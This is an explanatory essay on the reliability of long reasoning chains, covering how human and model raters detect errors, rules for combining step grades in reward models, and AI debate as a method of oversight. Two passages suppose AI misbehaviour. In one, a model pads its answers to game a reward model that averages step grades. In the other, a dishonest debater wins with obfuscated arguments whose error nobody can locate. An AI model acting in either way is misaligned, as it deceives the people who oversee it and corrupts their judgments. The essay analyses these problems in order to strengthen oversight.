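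The kernel checks that the statements follow from one another, but not that they mean what people think they mean. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, and that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare selected intermediate results with the papers they came from. Some of the Lean versions covered only the special case the proof needed and others used different definitions, but none of the differences Asher investigated turned out to be a mathematical error.

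A mismatch in an intermediate statement can't make the final theorem false, but it can mislead anyone who reuses that statement elsewhere. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, reports meeting this problem repeatedly while connecting two large Lean libraries, and argues that experts still have to judge whether definitions express the intended mathematics. How much they have to read varies greatly. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and uses only whole numbers. The classification of finite simple groups refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, all of which must be defined correctly for the theorem to mean what mathematicians take it to mean.

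## What a rater who finds no error should conclude

Models write most of their reasoning in ordinary language, which no proof checker can verify, so a rater has to read it. If a rater reads a twenty-step rationale and finds every step convincing, the rationale may still contain a mistake that the rater missed.

### The preface paradox

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a similar case, in which an author believes every statement in a new book. Readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that the new one contains a mistake, and admits this in the preface. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is true, the admission in the preface is false.

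Makinson tentatively answered that each belief is rational on its own but the whole set is not. He noted the unwelcome consequence that the author must change some beliefs to have a rational set. It is hard to see how, since the author doesn't know which statement is false. Another response is to deny that a person who believes each of many statements must also believe that all of them are true.

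The puzzle mostly disappears if the author has degrees of confidence instead of all-or-nothing beliefs. Suppose the book contains 1,000 independent statements and the author is 99.9 percent sure of each. The chance that they are all true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the author can consistently be confident in each statement and think that the book probably contains a mistake. A rater can likewise endorse every step of a rationale and doubt that they are all correct. The difficulty returns when the rater has to mark the rationale as simply correct or incorrect, because neither mark means "I found nothing wrong, but there is probably an error here."

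The mistakes in earlier books give Makinson's author a reason for doubt that does not depend on rereading the new one. Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that everyone should consult a record of past mistakes and successes. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them. After any piece of reasoning, we should therefore consider how often our reasoning has been right or has misled us, and allow for how complicated the question is.

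Hume observed that mathematicians do not fully trust a proof they have just found. Their confidence grows each time they go over it, grows more when their friends approve it, and is greatest when scholars generally accept it. Merchants with long accounts do not rely only on the accountant's skill either. They also rely on how the accounts are laid out, presumably in double-entry bookkeeping, where two sets of totals have to agree. A rater can sometimes make a similar check by testing the answer itself, for instance by putting a solution back into the original equation.

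Hume also argued that even a single addition must be slightly uncertain, because if every addition were certain, the total of a long account would be certain too, and nobody thinks it is. That uncertainty can be far too small to notice. If each addition is 99.99 percent reliable, a sum of 10,000 additions has only a 37 percent chance of being free of errors. A rater who examines one step at a time may therefore feel no doubt at any point.

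### What an inspection is worth

The value of an inspection depends on the *detection rate*, d, which is the probability that a rater notices an error that is present. If 5 percent of steps are wrong and the rater never objects to a correct one, the earlier formula for an imperfect proof checker applies to the rater too:

P(step correct | rater passes it) = 0.95 / [0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − d)]

The table gives the confidence a rater should have after finding no error in a chain whose steps each had a 95 percent chance of being correct before inspection. With d = 0.5, a rater who passes twenty independent steps should be 97.4 percent confident in each step but only about 59 percent confident that all of them are correct.

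| Detection rate | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no inspection) | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 88% | 59% | 7% |
| 75% | 94% | 77% | 27% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 99% | 95% | 77% |

To be 95 percent confident in a chain of twenty steps after finding no error, a rater must be able to catch about 95 percent of errors. For a hundred steps, the rater must be able to catch about 99 percent. A rater who catches only half of all errors should doubt the chain about as much as an unread chain half as long.

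The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, and that noticing or missing one error does not affect the chance of noticing another. A more general formula needs neither assumption. Write R for the chain's reliability before the inspection and m for the chance that a chain with an error gets past the rater. If the rater never objects to a chain without errors, then

P(no errors | rater finds none) = R / [R + (1 − R) × m]

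Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a model misreads the question in 5 percent of chains and then gets every step wrong. A rater with an independent 50 percent chance of noticing the fault at each of twenty steps would miss it at every step about one time in a million, so finding no error would be almost conclusive evidence that the chain is sound. But a rater who misreads the question in the same way will find no errors. If that happens with half of the faulty chains, the rater's confidence that the chain is sound should rise only from 95 to 97.4 percent. And if every chain contains exactly one error, a rater who finds none has missed it.

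Detection rates also vary from step to step, since nobody reads every line with equal care, but this may make little difference to how confident a rater should be. A rater who checks ten steps perfectly and skips the other ten should be 60 percent confident in the chain, which is almost as confident as a rater who catches half of the errors at every step should be. It is still better to spend the effort on the steps most likely to be wrong.

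Real raters also object to correct steps. Suppose a rater wrongly objects to 5 percent of them and still catches half of the errors. Finding nothing wrong in twenty steps then justifies 58 percent confidence that the chain is correct, compared with 59 percent if the rater raised no false alarms. False alarms hardly change what a clean inspection means, but they make clean inspections rare. Because they accumulate over a long chain as errors do, the rater will pass only 36 percent of the chains that are free of errors.

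Raters seldom know their own detection rate, and this should lower their confidence a little further. Suppose a rater thinks their detection rate is equally likely to be 90 percent or 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, and a rater who knew their rate was 50 percent should be 59 percent confident that a chain is correct after finding no error in twenty steps. The uncertain rater should be only 55 percent confident, because finding no error is evidence that their detection rate is the lower one.

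Hume thought that doubts of this sort would eventually destroy all belief. He argued that we should doubt our reasoning, then our estimate of its reliability, then our estimate of how reliable that estimate is, and so on. Hume claimed that any quantity, however large, must shrink to nothing if it is reduced infinitely many times. That is a mathematical mistake, because the quantity can stay well above zero if the reductions become small quickly enough. In the example, a rater whose detection rate averages 50 percent should be at least 53 percent confident, however uncertain that rate is. Hume himself did not accept the sceptical conclusion, because he thought that people go on believing things by nature.

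These percentages are all for the chance that every step is correct, but the final answer can be right even if a step is wrong. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, 22 percent of the chains with an error reached the right answer. If that rate also holds for chains whose errors a rater has missed, 59 percent confidence in the steps justifies about 69 percent confidence in the answer. The difference could be larger for models that often change course. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how statements in a model's reasoning depend on one another, found that most errors were not used to derive the final answer. In a manual check of these unused errors, the model had switched to another strategy in 40 percent of cases and had explicitly corrected itself in a third.

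### How often ordinary readers notice an error

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct test of people reading rationales, reported in *Critical or Compliant?*. They recruited 800 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw just one example: a picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

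The researchers started with reasoning that two annotators had checked for errors. They left some of it unchanged and put one of three kinds of error into the rest. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with the rest of the reasoning. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

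| Version of the reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

These figures are higher than the true detection rates, because some people who said "yes" would have said it about flawless reasoning too. If 15.5 percent of people report an error whatever they read, about 28 percent really noticed the omissions, 63 percent the contradictions and 60 percent the invented details. For example, a rater who notices errors at these rates and finds none in twenty steps, each 95 percent likely to be correct beforehand, should be 48 percent confident in the chain if the only possible errors are omissions and 68 percent confident if they are contradictions.

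An omission is hard to notice because there is no false sentence to object to. Some of the people who said "no" may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, which would be a minor failure. But omissions were the most common kind of error when Park and colleagues examined unedited explanations from six models, so a rater can't safely ignore them.

People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people whose example had no error, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. People who reported the error gave an average rating of 1.99. Across all participants, trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). Reporting an error correlated with lower trust (−0.45) and lower agreement (−0.29).

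These correlations do not clearly show that agreement makes people read less carefully. For a better test, the researchers also varied whether the verdict matched the one given in their collection of moral scenarios. When it matched, 4 percent of people reported an error in flawless reasoning and 55 percent reported a contradiction. When it did not match, both figures were much higher, at 27 and 82 percent, but the gap between them hardly changed (51 and 55 points). For omissions, the gap was 27 points when the verdict matched and 21 when it did not. A wrong verdict seems to have made people more suspicious in general without making them much better at telling good reasoning from bad.

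It can be sensible to suspect an argument whose conclusion seems wrong, since a wrong conclusion is evidence of a mistake somewhere. But a rater who likes the conclusion may stop looking for errors. Yeadon and colleagues demonstrated this in models by changing only the answer the rater believed was correct. In 177 cases, a model had found the exact step where a solution first went wrong. The model still passed the solution in 98 of those cases when the researchers told it that the solution's wrong answer was correct, but in only 2 when they gave it the true answer.

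Tone also affected how often people reported errors. Park and colleagues hedged some of the reasoning with words such as "might" and "perhaps", and made some of it sound confident with phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". Of the people who read hedged reasoning, 50.4 percent reported an error, compared with 40.5 percent for confident reasoning. These averages appear to include the flawless examples, so part of the difference may be fewer false alarms among people who read confident reasoning. Tone hardly changed agreement or trust.

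The experiment is limited evidence about raters. It was about moral judgment, where people already have opinions and there is no proof to check. The participants were not experts, and they answered a single yes-or-no question that did not require them to go through the reasoning line by line. Most importantly, Park and colleagues did not vary the number of steps, so their results show how easily people miss an error, but not whether people allow for the greater chance of error in a longer chain.

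### Experts and models as raters

Expert readers have trouble with long reasoning too. Before their main study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators read the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on which step was the first wrong one. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of errors in long tasks that models carry out alone, had three annotators independently inspect every step. Their agreement on which steps were wrong was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers counted a step as wrong only if all three annotators marked it, which avoids false alarms but leaves out any error that one of them missed.

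Readers also look in different places. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some people said they first judged the model's overall plan, while others went to key assumptions or looked for signs of difficulty, such as repetition. Many found long reasoning overwhelming and struggled to connect premises with conclusions when the model corrected itself or jumped between ideas. Two raters who both find nothing wrong may have checked different parts of the chain. If so, their combined verdict is more valuable than two similar readings, as long as each checked something properly.

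Models are easier to test on a large scale. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a collection of 1,236 long solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. Each solution is divided into an average of 16 sections, and people with master's degrees or doctorates marked the sections that contained errors. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, found 57 percent of the faulty sections, and only 37 percent of the sections it flagged were faulty. Models were generally best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting a bad choice of strategy.

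When He and colleagues prompted models to criticise whole solutions, the models' scores fell markedly between solutions of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and solutions of 4,000 to 7,000. If this is generally true of raters, a long chain is harder to trust for two reasons, since it has more places for an error and the rater is less likely to notice each one. In the earlier table, a rater who notices 90 percent of errors and finds none in a five-step chain should be 97 percent confident that the chain is correct. If the detection rate fell to 50 percent for a twenty-step chain, the rater should be only 59 percent confident after finding no error.

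The models in that study are now old, but later ones still miss many errors. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Reasoning Jury*, using Hard2Verify, the set of olympiad solutions in which 58 percent of the steps are correct. Claude Opus 4.6 found 62.5 percent of the wrong steps. Its published scores imply that a step it passed was correct about 77 percent of the time. That is well above 58 percent, but far too low to justify trusting a whole solution because Opus passed every step. GPT-5.4 did considerably better, with a combined score of 83.9 to Opus's 73.7.

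The same calculation can be done for whole chains using the physics solutions, about 55 percent of which were free of errors. Among the solutions that Fable 5 accepted without seeing the right answer, about 81 percent were error-free, and the figure was the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was only about 64 percent for Kimi K3 and Grok 4.3, and for the older Qwen 2.5 72B it was about 3 points above the 55 percent for all solutions. So even a solution accepted by one of the best of these raters had nearly a one in five chance of containing an error.

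A model can correctly reject a faulty chain by luck, without finding the fault, just as a chain can reach the right answer by luck. On average, the eight models in that study identified the first error in only 26 percent of the faulty solutions. They found no error in 38 percent, and in the rest they objected to an earlier or later step.

#### Checking more than once

A second reading should help, as Hume's mathematicians thought. If a rater catches half of all errors on each reading, and the readings are independent, two readings together catch three-quarters of them. A rater who finds no error in twenty steps can then be 77 percent confident that there is none, up from 59 percent after one reading.

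Repeated readings by the same model are not independent. Park and colleagues asked a model to check the same chains five times each, and it caught omissions in 28.4 percent of the checks. Independent checks would have caught about 81 percent of the omissions at least once, but these caught only 42 percent. The model missed the other 58 percent all five times, and there is little reason to think a sixth check would have found many of them.

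Changing the instructions made more difference. When Park and colleagues asked models whether the reasoning contained an error, the models found 31 percent of omissions. When the instructions defined the three kinds of error, the models found 79 percent. The false alarm rate was 20 percent in both cases. A third version told the models to look specifically for missing premises, which raised detection to 90 percent but false alarms to 50 percent. If half of the chains contained an omission, a chain that passed would be sound 54 percent of the time with the first instructions, 79 percent with the second and 83 percent with the third. A pass under the third version is therefore only slightly more reliable than under the second, and the third version rejects half of the sound chains.

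Several raters can also pool their objections. Wang and colleagues ran the model gpt-oss-120b three times on each olympiad solution. At least one run flagged 74 percent of the wrong steps, but two or more flagged only 52 percent, so a majority vote would miss many errors that only one run had found. When the three runs discussed their objections before a final verdict, they caught 79 percent.

In the same paper, a jury of large models read 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME competition. Of these solutions, 80 percent had the right answer. The jury found no fault worth acting on in 1,043 solutions, and only 12 of those had a wrong answer. Finding no such fault thus raised the chance of a right answer from 80 to almost 99 percent. However, the jury also objected to a third of the solutions with right answers, some of which contained real mistakes in their reasoning. Competition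 problems with a single numerical answer are probably a favourable case, and the figures do not show how many of the 1,043 solutions were free of errors.

### Whether raters overestimate long chains

These studies measure whether raters notice errors, but not conjunctive overestimation, which is a mistake in combining probabilities. No published experiment appears to have asked raters both how likely each step of a rationale is to be correct and how likely the whole rationale is to be free of errors. The claim that raters overestimate long chains is therefore an inference from experiments with marbles, spinners and similar events.

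The closest approach is in the study by Yeadon and colleagues, which tested models instead of people. Each model estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that a whole solution contained an error. In a separate test, the models received the solution one step at a time and estimated the probability that the current step introduced the first error, assuming someone had already checked the earlier steps. These estimates give almost exactly the step reliabilities that the chain rule requires. Multiplying those reliabilities together and comparing the product with the model's rating of the whole solution would show whether the model was consistent. The researchers instead collected the overall ratings to see how well each model could rank faulty solutions above sound ones.

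An experiment on people could use the same questions with rationales whose errors are known. It would need to vary the number of steps while keeping their average reliability the same, because otherwise low confidence in a long chain might reflect harder steps. Participants would also need to estimate the probability that each step is correct given that the earlier ones are, since only those probabilities can be multiplied without assuming independence.

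Such an experiment could separate two kinds of overconfidence that can produce the same overall estimate. Suppose a chain of twenty steps, each 95 percent reliable, has a 36 percent chance of being free of errors, and two raters both put that chance at 90 percent. The first correctly rates each step at 95 percent but underestimates how the risks compound. The second rates each step at 99.5 percent, which multiplies to about 90 percent but understates the risk at every step. Teaching the first rater to multiply the probabilities would correct the estimate, but the second already does this and needs better information about how often the steps are wrong.

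## How one overall grade relates to the grades of the steps

A rater who has judged each step of a rationale needs a rule for combining those judgments into one score, and so does a program that picks the best of several solutions. The choice of rule matters because two rules can give different solutions the highest score, even when every step grade is accurate.

### Mean, weakest step and product

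Three rules are common. The *mean* adds up the step probabilities and divides by the number of steps. The *weakest-step* score, or minimum, is the lowest step probability. The *product* multiplies all the step probabilities together.

Suppose a model writes three solutions to the same problem. Solution A has 5 steps, each with a 94 percent chance of being correct. Solution B has 20 steps at 95 percent each. Solution C has 19 steps at 99 percent and one at 60 percent.

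| Solution | Mean | Weakest step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5 steps at 94% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| B: 20 steps at 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| C: 19 steps at 99%, one at 60% | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Solution C ranks first by the mean of its step grades, B by its weakest step and A by the product of its step grades. Each solution also ranks last under one of these rules.

The mean of the step grades is the share of steps we should expect to be correct. For C, that is about 19.4 of 20 steps, whether or not the errors are independent. This is useful for a list of unrelated facts, where readers can still use the true ones if one is false. But the mean does not depend on the number of steps, so a rater who grades a chain by its mean will overrate long chains.

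The weakest step's score equals the chain's reliability if that step is wrong whenever any other step is, as when a single misreading causes every error, but is too high otherwise.

If each number is a step reliability, the product is the chance that every step is correct. It is also the chance of a right answer under two more assumptions, which *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) states as axioms: a solution with only correct steps has a right answer, and a solution with any incorrect step has a wrong one. All the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected fit the first axiom, but many break the second.

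If graders mark each step as either right or wrong, the weakest-step score and the product are the same. Both are 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. But a solution with one wrong step in twenty has a mean score of 0.95.

Another advantage of the product is that it doesn't depend on where one step ends and the next begins. Suppose someone rewrites C's 60 percent step as ten smaller steps at 95 percent each. Ten such steps have about a 60 percent chance of all being correct, so the argument is as risky as before and the product hardly changes. But the weakest-step score rises from 0.60 to 0.95, and the mean also rises slightly.

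### What a reward model would learn

Developers often train a *reward model* to predict the grades raters would give, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters' overall grades follow the wrong rule, the reward model should learn that rule too. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

A reward model trained on overall grades from raters who average the step grades would score C above A, although A is much more likely to be free of errors. A language model trained with that reward model could then raise its score by adding steps that are almost certain to be correct, such as restating the question.

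Grades based on the weakest step would not reward this padding, but they would reward splitting a doubtful step into several that each look safe. Grades based on the product would reward neither, though they could encourage a model to leave steps out. If A showed only two of its five steps, the product would rise to 0.88, even though the missing steps might still be wrong. Readers are also worse at noticing omissions than other kinds of error.

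Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning tends to get higher average grades. In MME-Emotion, a benchmark on recognising emotions in videos, a model judges each reasoning step, and the reasoning score is the mean share of steps judged correct. *OmniOPSD* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that across 17 models, those that wrote more steps tended to have higher reasoning scores, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Two models gave almost no reasoning and so scored close to zero, but the correlation was still 0.69 without them.

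This does not show that padding raises scores, since better models may write more. The model that Cheng and colleagues trained wrote the most steps, 6.7 on average, but scored 60.3 percent, while GPT-4o averaged 4.4 steps and scored 79.8 percent.

### Labels on answers and labels on steps

Developers can also train reward models without asking raters for an overall grade. An *answer label* records whether a solution's final answer is right, which a program can often check against a known answer. A *step label* records whether one step is correct. Researchers call training on answer labels *outcome supervision* and training on step labels *process supervision*. A model that scores individual steps is called a *process reward model*.

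Grading a solution only by its final answer gives every step the same grade, so faulty steps are marked right if the answer is right, and sound steps are marked wrong if it is wrong. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, tested how much good reasoning there is in solutions with wrong answers. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 such solutions, and it answered 42 percent of the questions in the 2024 AIME competition correctly. The same model scored 53 percent when trained instead on 19,000 solutions with right answers to the same problems. A standard version of the model, without either kind of training, scored 10 percent.

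Solutions with wrong answers evidently contain a lot worth learning. But some of the gain may come from their style, because a stronger model wrote them and the smaller model may have learned to reason at greater length.

Step labels avoid this problem but require a rule about what happens after a mistake. Yang and colleagues count a step as wrong if it carries on from a wrong step. They count a later step as correct if it repairs the mistake or tries a different approach. Under this rule, a twenty-step solution that goes wrong at step 4 and changes course at step 14 has ten wrong steps and a mean grade of 0.5. If only the original false statement counts as wrong, the mean is 0.95, but the product of the grades is 0 under both rules.

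Some step labels measure more than correctness. Under the labelling instructions for *VersaPRM* (2025), a step is bad if checking it would take extensive effort, so a low score can mean that the step is hard to verify. Multiplying such scores does not give the probability that a solution is free of errors.

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of label is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Human labellers marked steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 step labels. They stopped at the first mistake in each solution, so every step they labelled followed only steps they had accepted. The scores of a reward model trained on these labels should therefore be close to step reliabilities.

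Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by the probability that all its steps are correct, which they calculated by multiplying the probabilities for the individual steps. They then used the reward model that graded the steps to select one of many solutions to each problem. The selected solution had the right answer for 78 percent of the problems, compared with 72 percent for a reward model trained on whether the final answer was correct. Using the lowest step probability instead of the product made little difference.

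### Comparisons of the rules

Paying people to label steps is expensive, so many developers use *Monte Carlo estimation* instead. A model continues a partial solution several times, and the latest step gets a score based on how many continuations reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that these scores should not be multiplied. Suppose a solution has five steps, and four out of five continuations from each step succeed. The solution has about an 80 percent chance of being right, but the product of the five scores is only 0.33 because it counts the same uncertainty five times.

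For scores of this kind, the paper recommends using the last step's score alone. In its tests, this did significantly better than using the product of the steps' scores or the lowest score, for several reward models trained with Monte Carlo estimation. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also uses the last step's score. By the last step, little of the solution is left to continue, so this score is close to a judgment of the answer and reveals little about the argument.

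Even when scores do measure whether each step is correct, their product isn't clearly the best overall grade in practice. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared the product, minimum, mean and maximum of the step scores. The maximum did poorly and the mean had a slight advantage. The researchers still chose the minimum, on the grounds that a single error invalidates a whole proof. That principle supports the product at least as well, because the minimum ignores the risk of error at every other step.

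*Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules for choosing the best of eight solutions to problems that include images. The geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n step grades) was the best or close to the best throughout. Like the ordinary mean, it does not fall just because a solution is longer. It would rank C first, at 0.966, and A last.

Rules that ignore length may do well in these comparisons for several reasons. The comparisons usually measure how often the chosen solution has the right answer, and a long solution may contain a mistake that the model later corrects. Reward models can also be slightly too cautious. If one gives every sound step a score of 0.98, the product for a flawless fifty-step solution is only 0.36. And if the candidate solutions to a problem are of similar length, taking length into account helps little. A rule that is good at finding right answers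 may therefore be a poor guide to whether a rationale contains an error.

*SCAN* (2025) graded each solution by the score of either its weakest step or its last step, and tested two ways of using these grades to choose an answer. One picked the solution with the highest grade. The other added up the grades of all the solutions that gave the same answer, and picked the answer with the highest total. Adding up the grades worked better, presumably because agreement between solutions is evidence that the steps of a single solution can't provide.

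Researchers have not settled on one rule for combining step grades into an overall grade. *TrajSelector* (2025) uses the mean, and *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the product. Despite its title, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for its own method. It uses the lowest step grade for some of the methods it compares, because their original papers did. This is fair to each method, but some of the difference between two methods could be due to the combining rule.

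### Two scores from the same step labels

The mean and the all-or-nothing score can differ widely even for short chains. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) had people check 120 chains in which four models answered questions about American civil procedure. The *soundness* of a chain is the share of its premises, or intermediate steps, that are free of errors. Its *correctness* is 1 if every premise and the final answer are right, and 0 otherwise. The table gives each model's averages over 30 chains.

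| Model | Soundness | Right answer | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 69% | 33% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 27% | 13% |

Soundness and correctness come from the same labels, so the gap between them isn't caused by people grading steps generously and whole chains harshly. Most of it comes from how the two scores are calculated. A chain with one bad premise out of five has a soundness of 80 percent and a correctness of 0.

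The gap also depends on how the errors are spread. GPT-4-turbo wrote about 4.6 premises per chain on the full set of 175 questions. If 75 percent of those premises were sound and the errors were independent, only about 26 percent of its chains would have no bad premise. But at least 50 percent had none, so its errors must have been concentrated in a minority of chains. The same calculation for the other three models comes within 4 percentage points of their actual correctness.

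Mishra and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the chains for all 175 questions. Mistral and Llama had almost the same correctness, at 13 and 14 percent, even though GPT-4o labeled 62 percent of Mistral's premises sound and only 49 percent of Llama's. Mistral's chains were longer, averaging 5.1 premises to Llama's 3.7, so it had more chances to make a mistake.

Correctness in this study is stricter than chain reliability. An irrelevant premise counts as an error even if it is true, so a chain can fail without containing a false statement.

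### When the answer affects the grades of the steps

All of these rules assume that the overall score follows from the step grades. But a rater who already has an opinion about the answer may grade the steps to match it.

Cheng and colleagues examined GPT-4o's grades for 6,500 of their model's responses on the emotion benchmark. When GPT-4o judged the final prediction correct, it also passed 94.1 percent of the reasoning steps on average. When it judged the prediction wrong, it passed only 35.3 percent, and it failed every step in 39 percent of those responses. If it had failed steps independently at the same overall rate, it would have failed every step in only about 8 percent of them.

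The judge may have marked steps down merely because the prediction was wrong, or the steps may really have been wrong together. A model that mistakes sarcasm for happiness will probably also misdescribe the speaker's face, voice and words. The last reasoning step usually named the predicted emotion, so it would naturally fail when the prediction was wrong. In responses with a wrong prediction, the judge passed 22 percent of last steps, compared with 38 percent of first steps.

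Other researchers have treated a link between step grades and right answers as a good sign. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) reports that solutions to science problems with images got higher step scores when their answers were right, and cites this as further evidence that the scores were valid. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from 100 solutions that a model judged against detailed criteria. A good judge's grades should show this link, because good reasoning leads to right answers more often, but so would the grades of a judge who looked at the answer first and marked the steps to match.

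Yeadon and colleagues changed only the answer that the models were told was correct, so their experiment can distinguish between these. Across 82 solutions with a wrong answer, the seven models reported an error 66 percentage points less often when they were told the wrong answer was correct than when they were told the true one, and 39 points less often than when they had no information about the answer. Even the best judges were affected. Fable 5 reported an error in 83 percent of these solutions when it had no answer to compare, but in only 19 percent when it was told the wrong answer was correct.

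The researchers also gave the models 50 error-free solutions, each with a wrong answer presented as correct. Reports of an error rose by 58 points. In 165 of the 199 cases where a model changed its verdict in this way, it placed the error at a sound step in the middle of the reasoning and not at the conclusion.

Answer keys can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. A judge that relies on a wrong answer will tend to pass faulty reasoning that reaches it and to report errors in sound reasoning that doesn't.

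A correct answer key can also make a judge seem better at checking reasoning than it is. Yeadon and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty solutions a judge rejects and the share of sound ones it accepts. Giving eight models the right answers raised their average score from 0.637 to 0.796. But a program that ignored the reasoning and rejected every solution whose answer differed from the key would score 0.888. It would wrongly accept all 24 solutions that had a right answer but a faulty step. The key did not noticeably help the models on those solutions either.

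Some systems are designed to give the final answer more weight than the steps. In *PRISM* (2026), a model grades each step and the final answer. A solution scores at least 0.5 if the model marks the answer right and less than 0.3 if it marks the answer wrong, and the share of correct steps only moves the score within those limits. A solution with mostly faulty steps can therefore score higher than one with only sound steps. This makes sense for finding the right answer, but it makes the score of little use for judging the argument.

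Grading each step before seeing the next would keep the final answer from influencing the grades. In one test, Yeadon and colleagues showed models one step at a time and rejected a solution if the model objected to any step. Balanced accuracy was 0.614, slightly lower than the 0.637 when the models read whole solutions without a key, and the models found the exact first error in 20 percent of faulty solutions instead of 26 percent. One likely reason is that false alarms add up over many separate verdicts. Another is that a later step can reveal a mistake in an earlier one, and the models could not go back and change their grades.

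## Long arguments in which every step looks sound

Nobody can check every step of an argument with thousands of steps, so someone has to choose which ones to check. In *AI debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a second model makes that choice. One model defends an answer, and an equally capable opponent tries to show that the answer is wrong. They narrow their disagreement to one small claim, and a person judges only that claim. The verdict decides which model wins, and developers train both models to win.

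*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. An opposing model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the finished program will use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

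If the opposing debater can always find a faulty step, the person judging needs to check only one step, however long the argument is. The original theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could find every fault, which real debaters can't do.

### Faults that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe debates over physics questions in which people played all the parts. One question was about icebergs and another was about a ball on a string. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. They were therefore careful readers who could not easily work out the answer themselves.

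The debater defending the wrong answer could often give an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong.

The honest debater can then say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier example with the twenty-sided die, that the argument has twenty steps and exactly one error, equally likely to be anywhere. The honest debater is right to give each step a 95 percent chance of being correct, even though the whole argument is certainly wrong. But if the judge examines one step and favours whoever gave the more accurate probability for it, a dishonest debater who claims 100 percent will win 19 times out of 20.

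Barnes and Christiano tried to fix this with a scoring rule that heavily penalises debaters who are confident and wrong, but the judge then has to make very fine distinctions. They wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already contained about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent confidence. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident of a single claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

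Suppose, for example, that the honest debater assigns a claim a probability of 99.9 percent and the opponent assigns it 96 percent. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the honest debater scores better only if the judge is more than about 98.9 percent confident of the claim, so a judge who is 98 percent confident will favour the opponent.

Small differences in the reliability of each step compound. If an argument has sixty independent steps, the chance that they are all right is 94 percent when each step has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, but only 9 percent when each has a 96 percent chance. Few judges could detect that difference of about 4 points per step.

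### Why a sound argument looks the same

Now suppose the long argument is sound and the debater opposing it is dishonest. This debater can claim there must be a mistake somewhere, admit to not knowing where, and give each step a small chance of being wrong. The honest debater said exactly the same about the obfuscated argument. In both debates, the judge hears one side say that errors are unlikely enough to trust the argument and the other side deny it.

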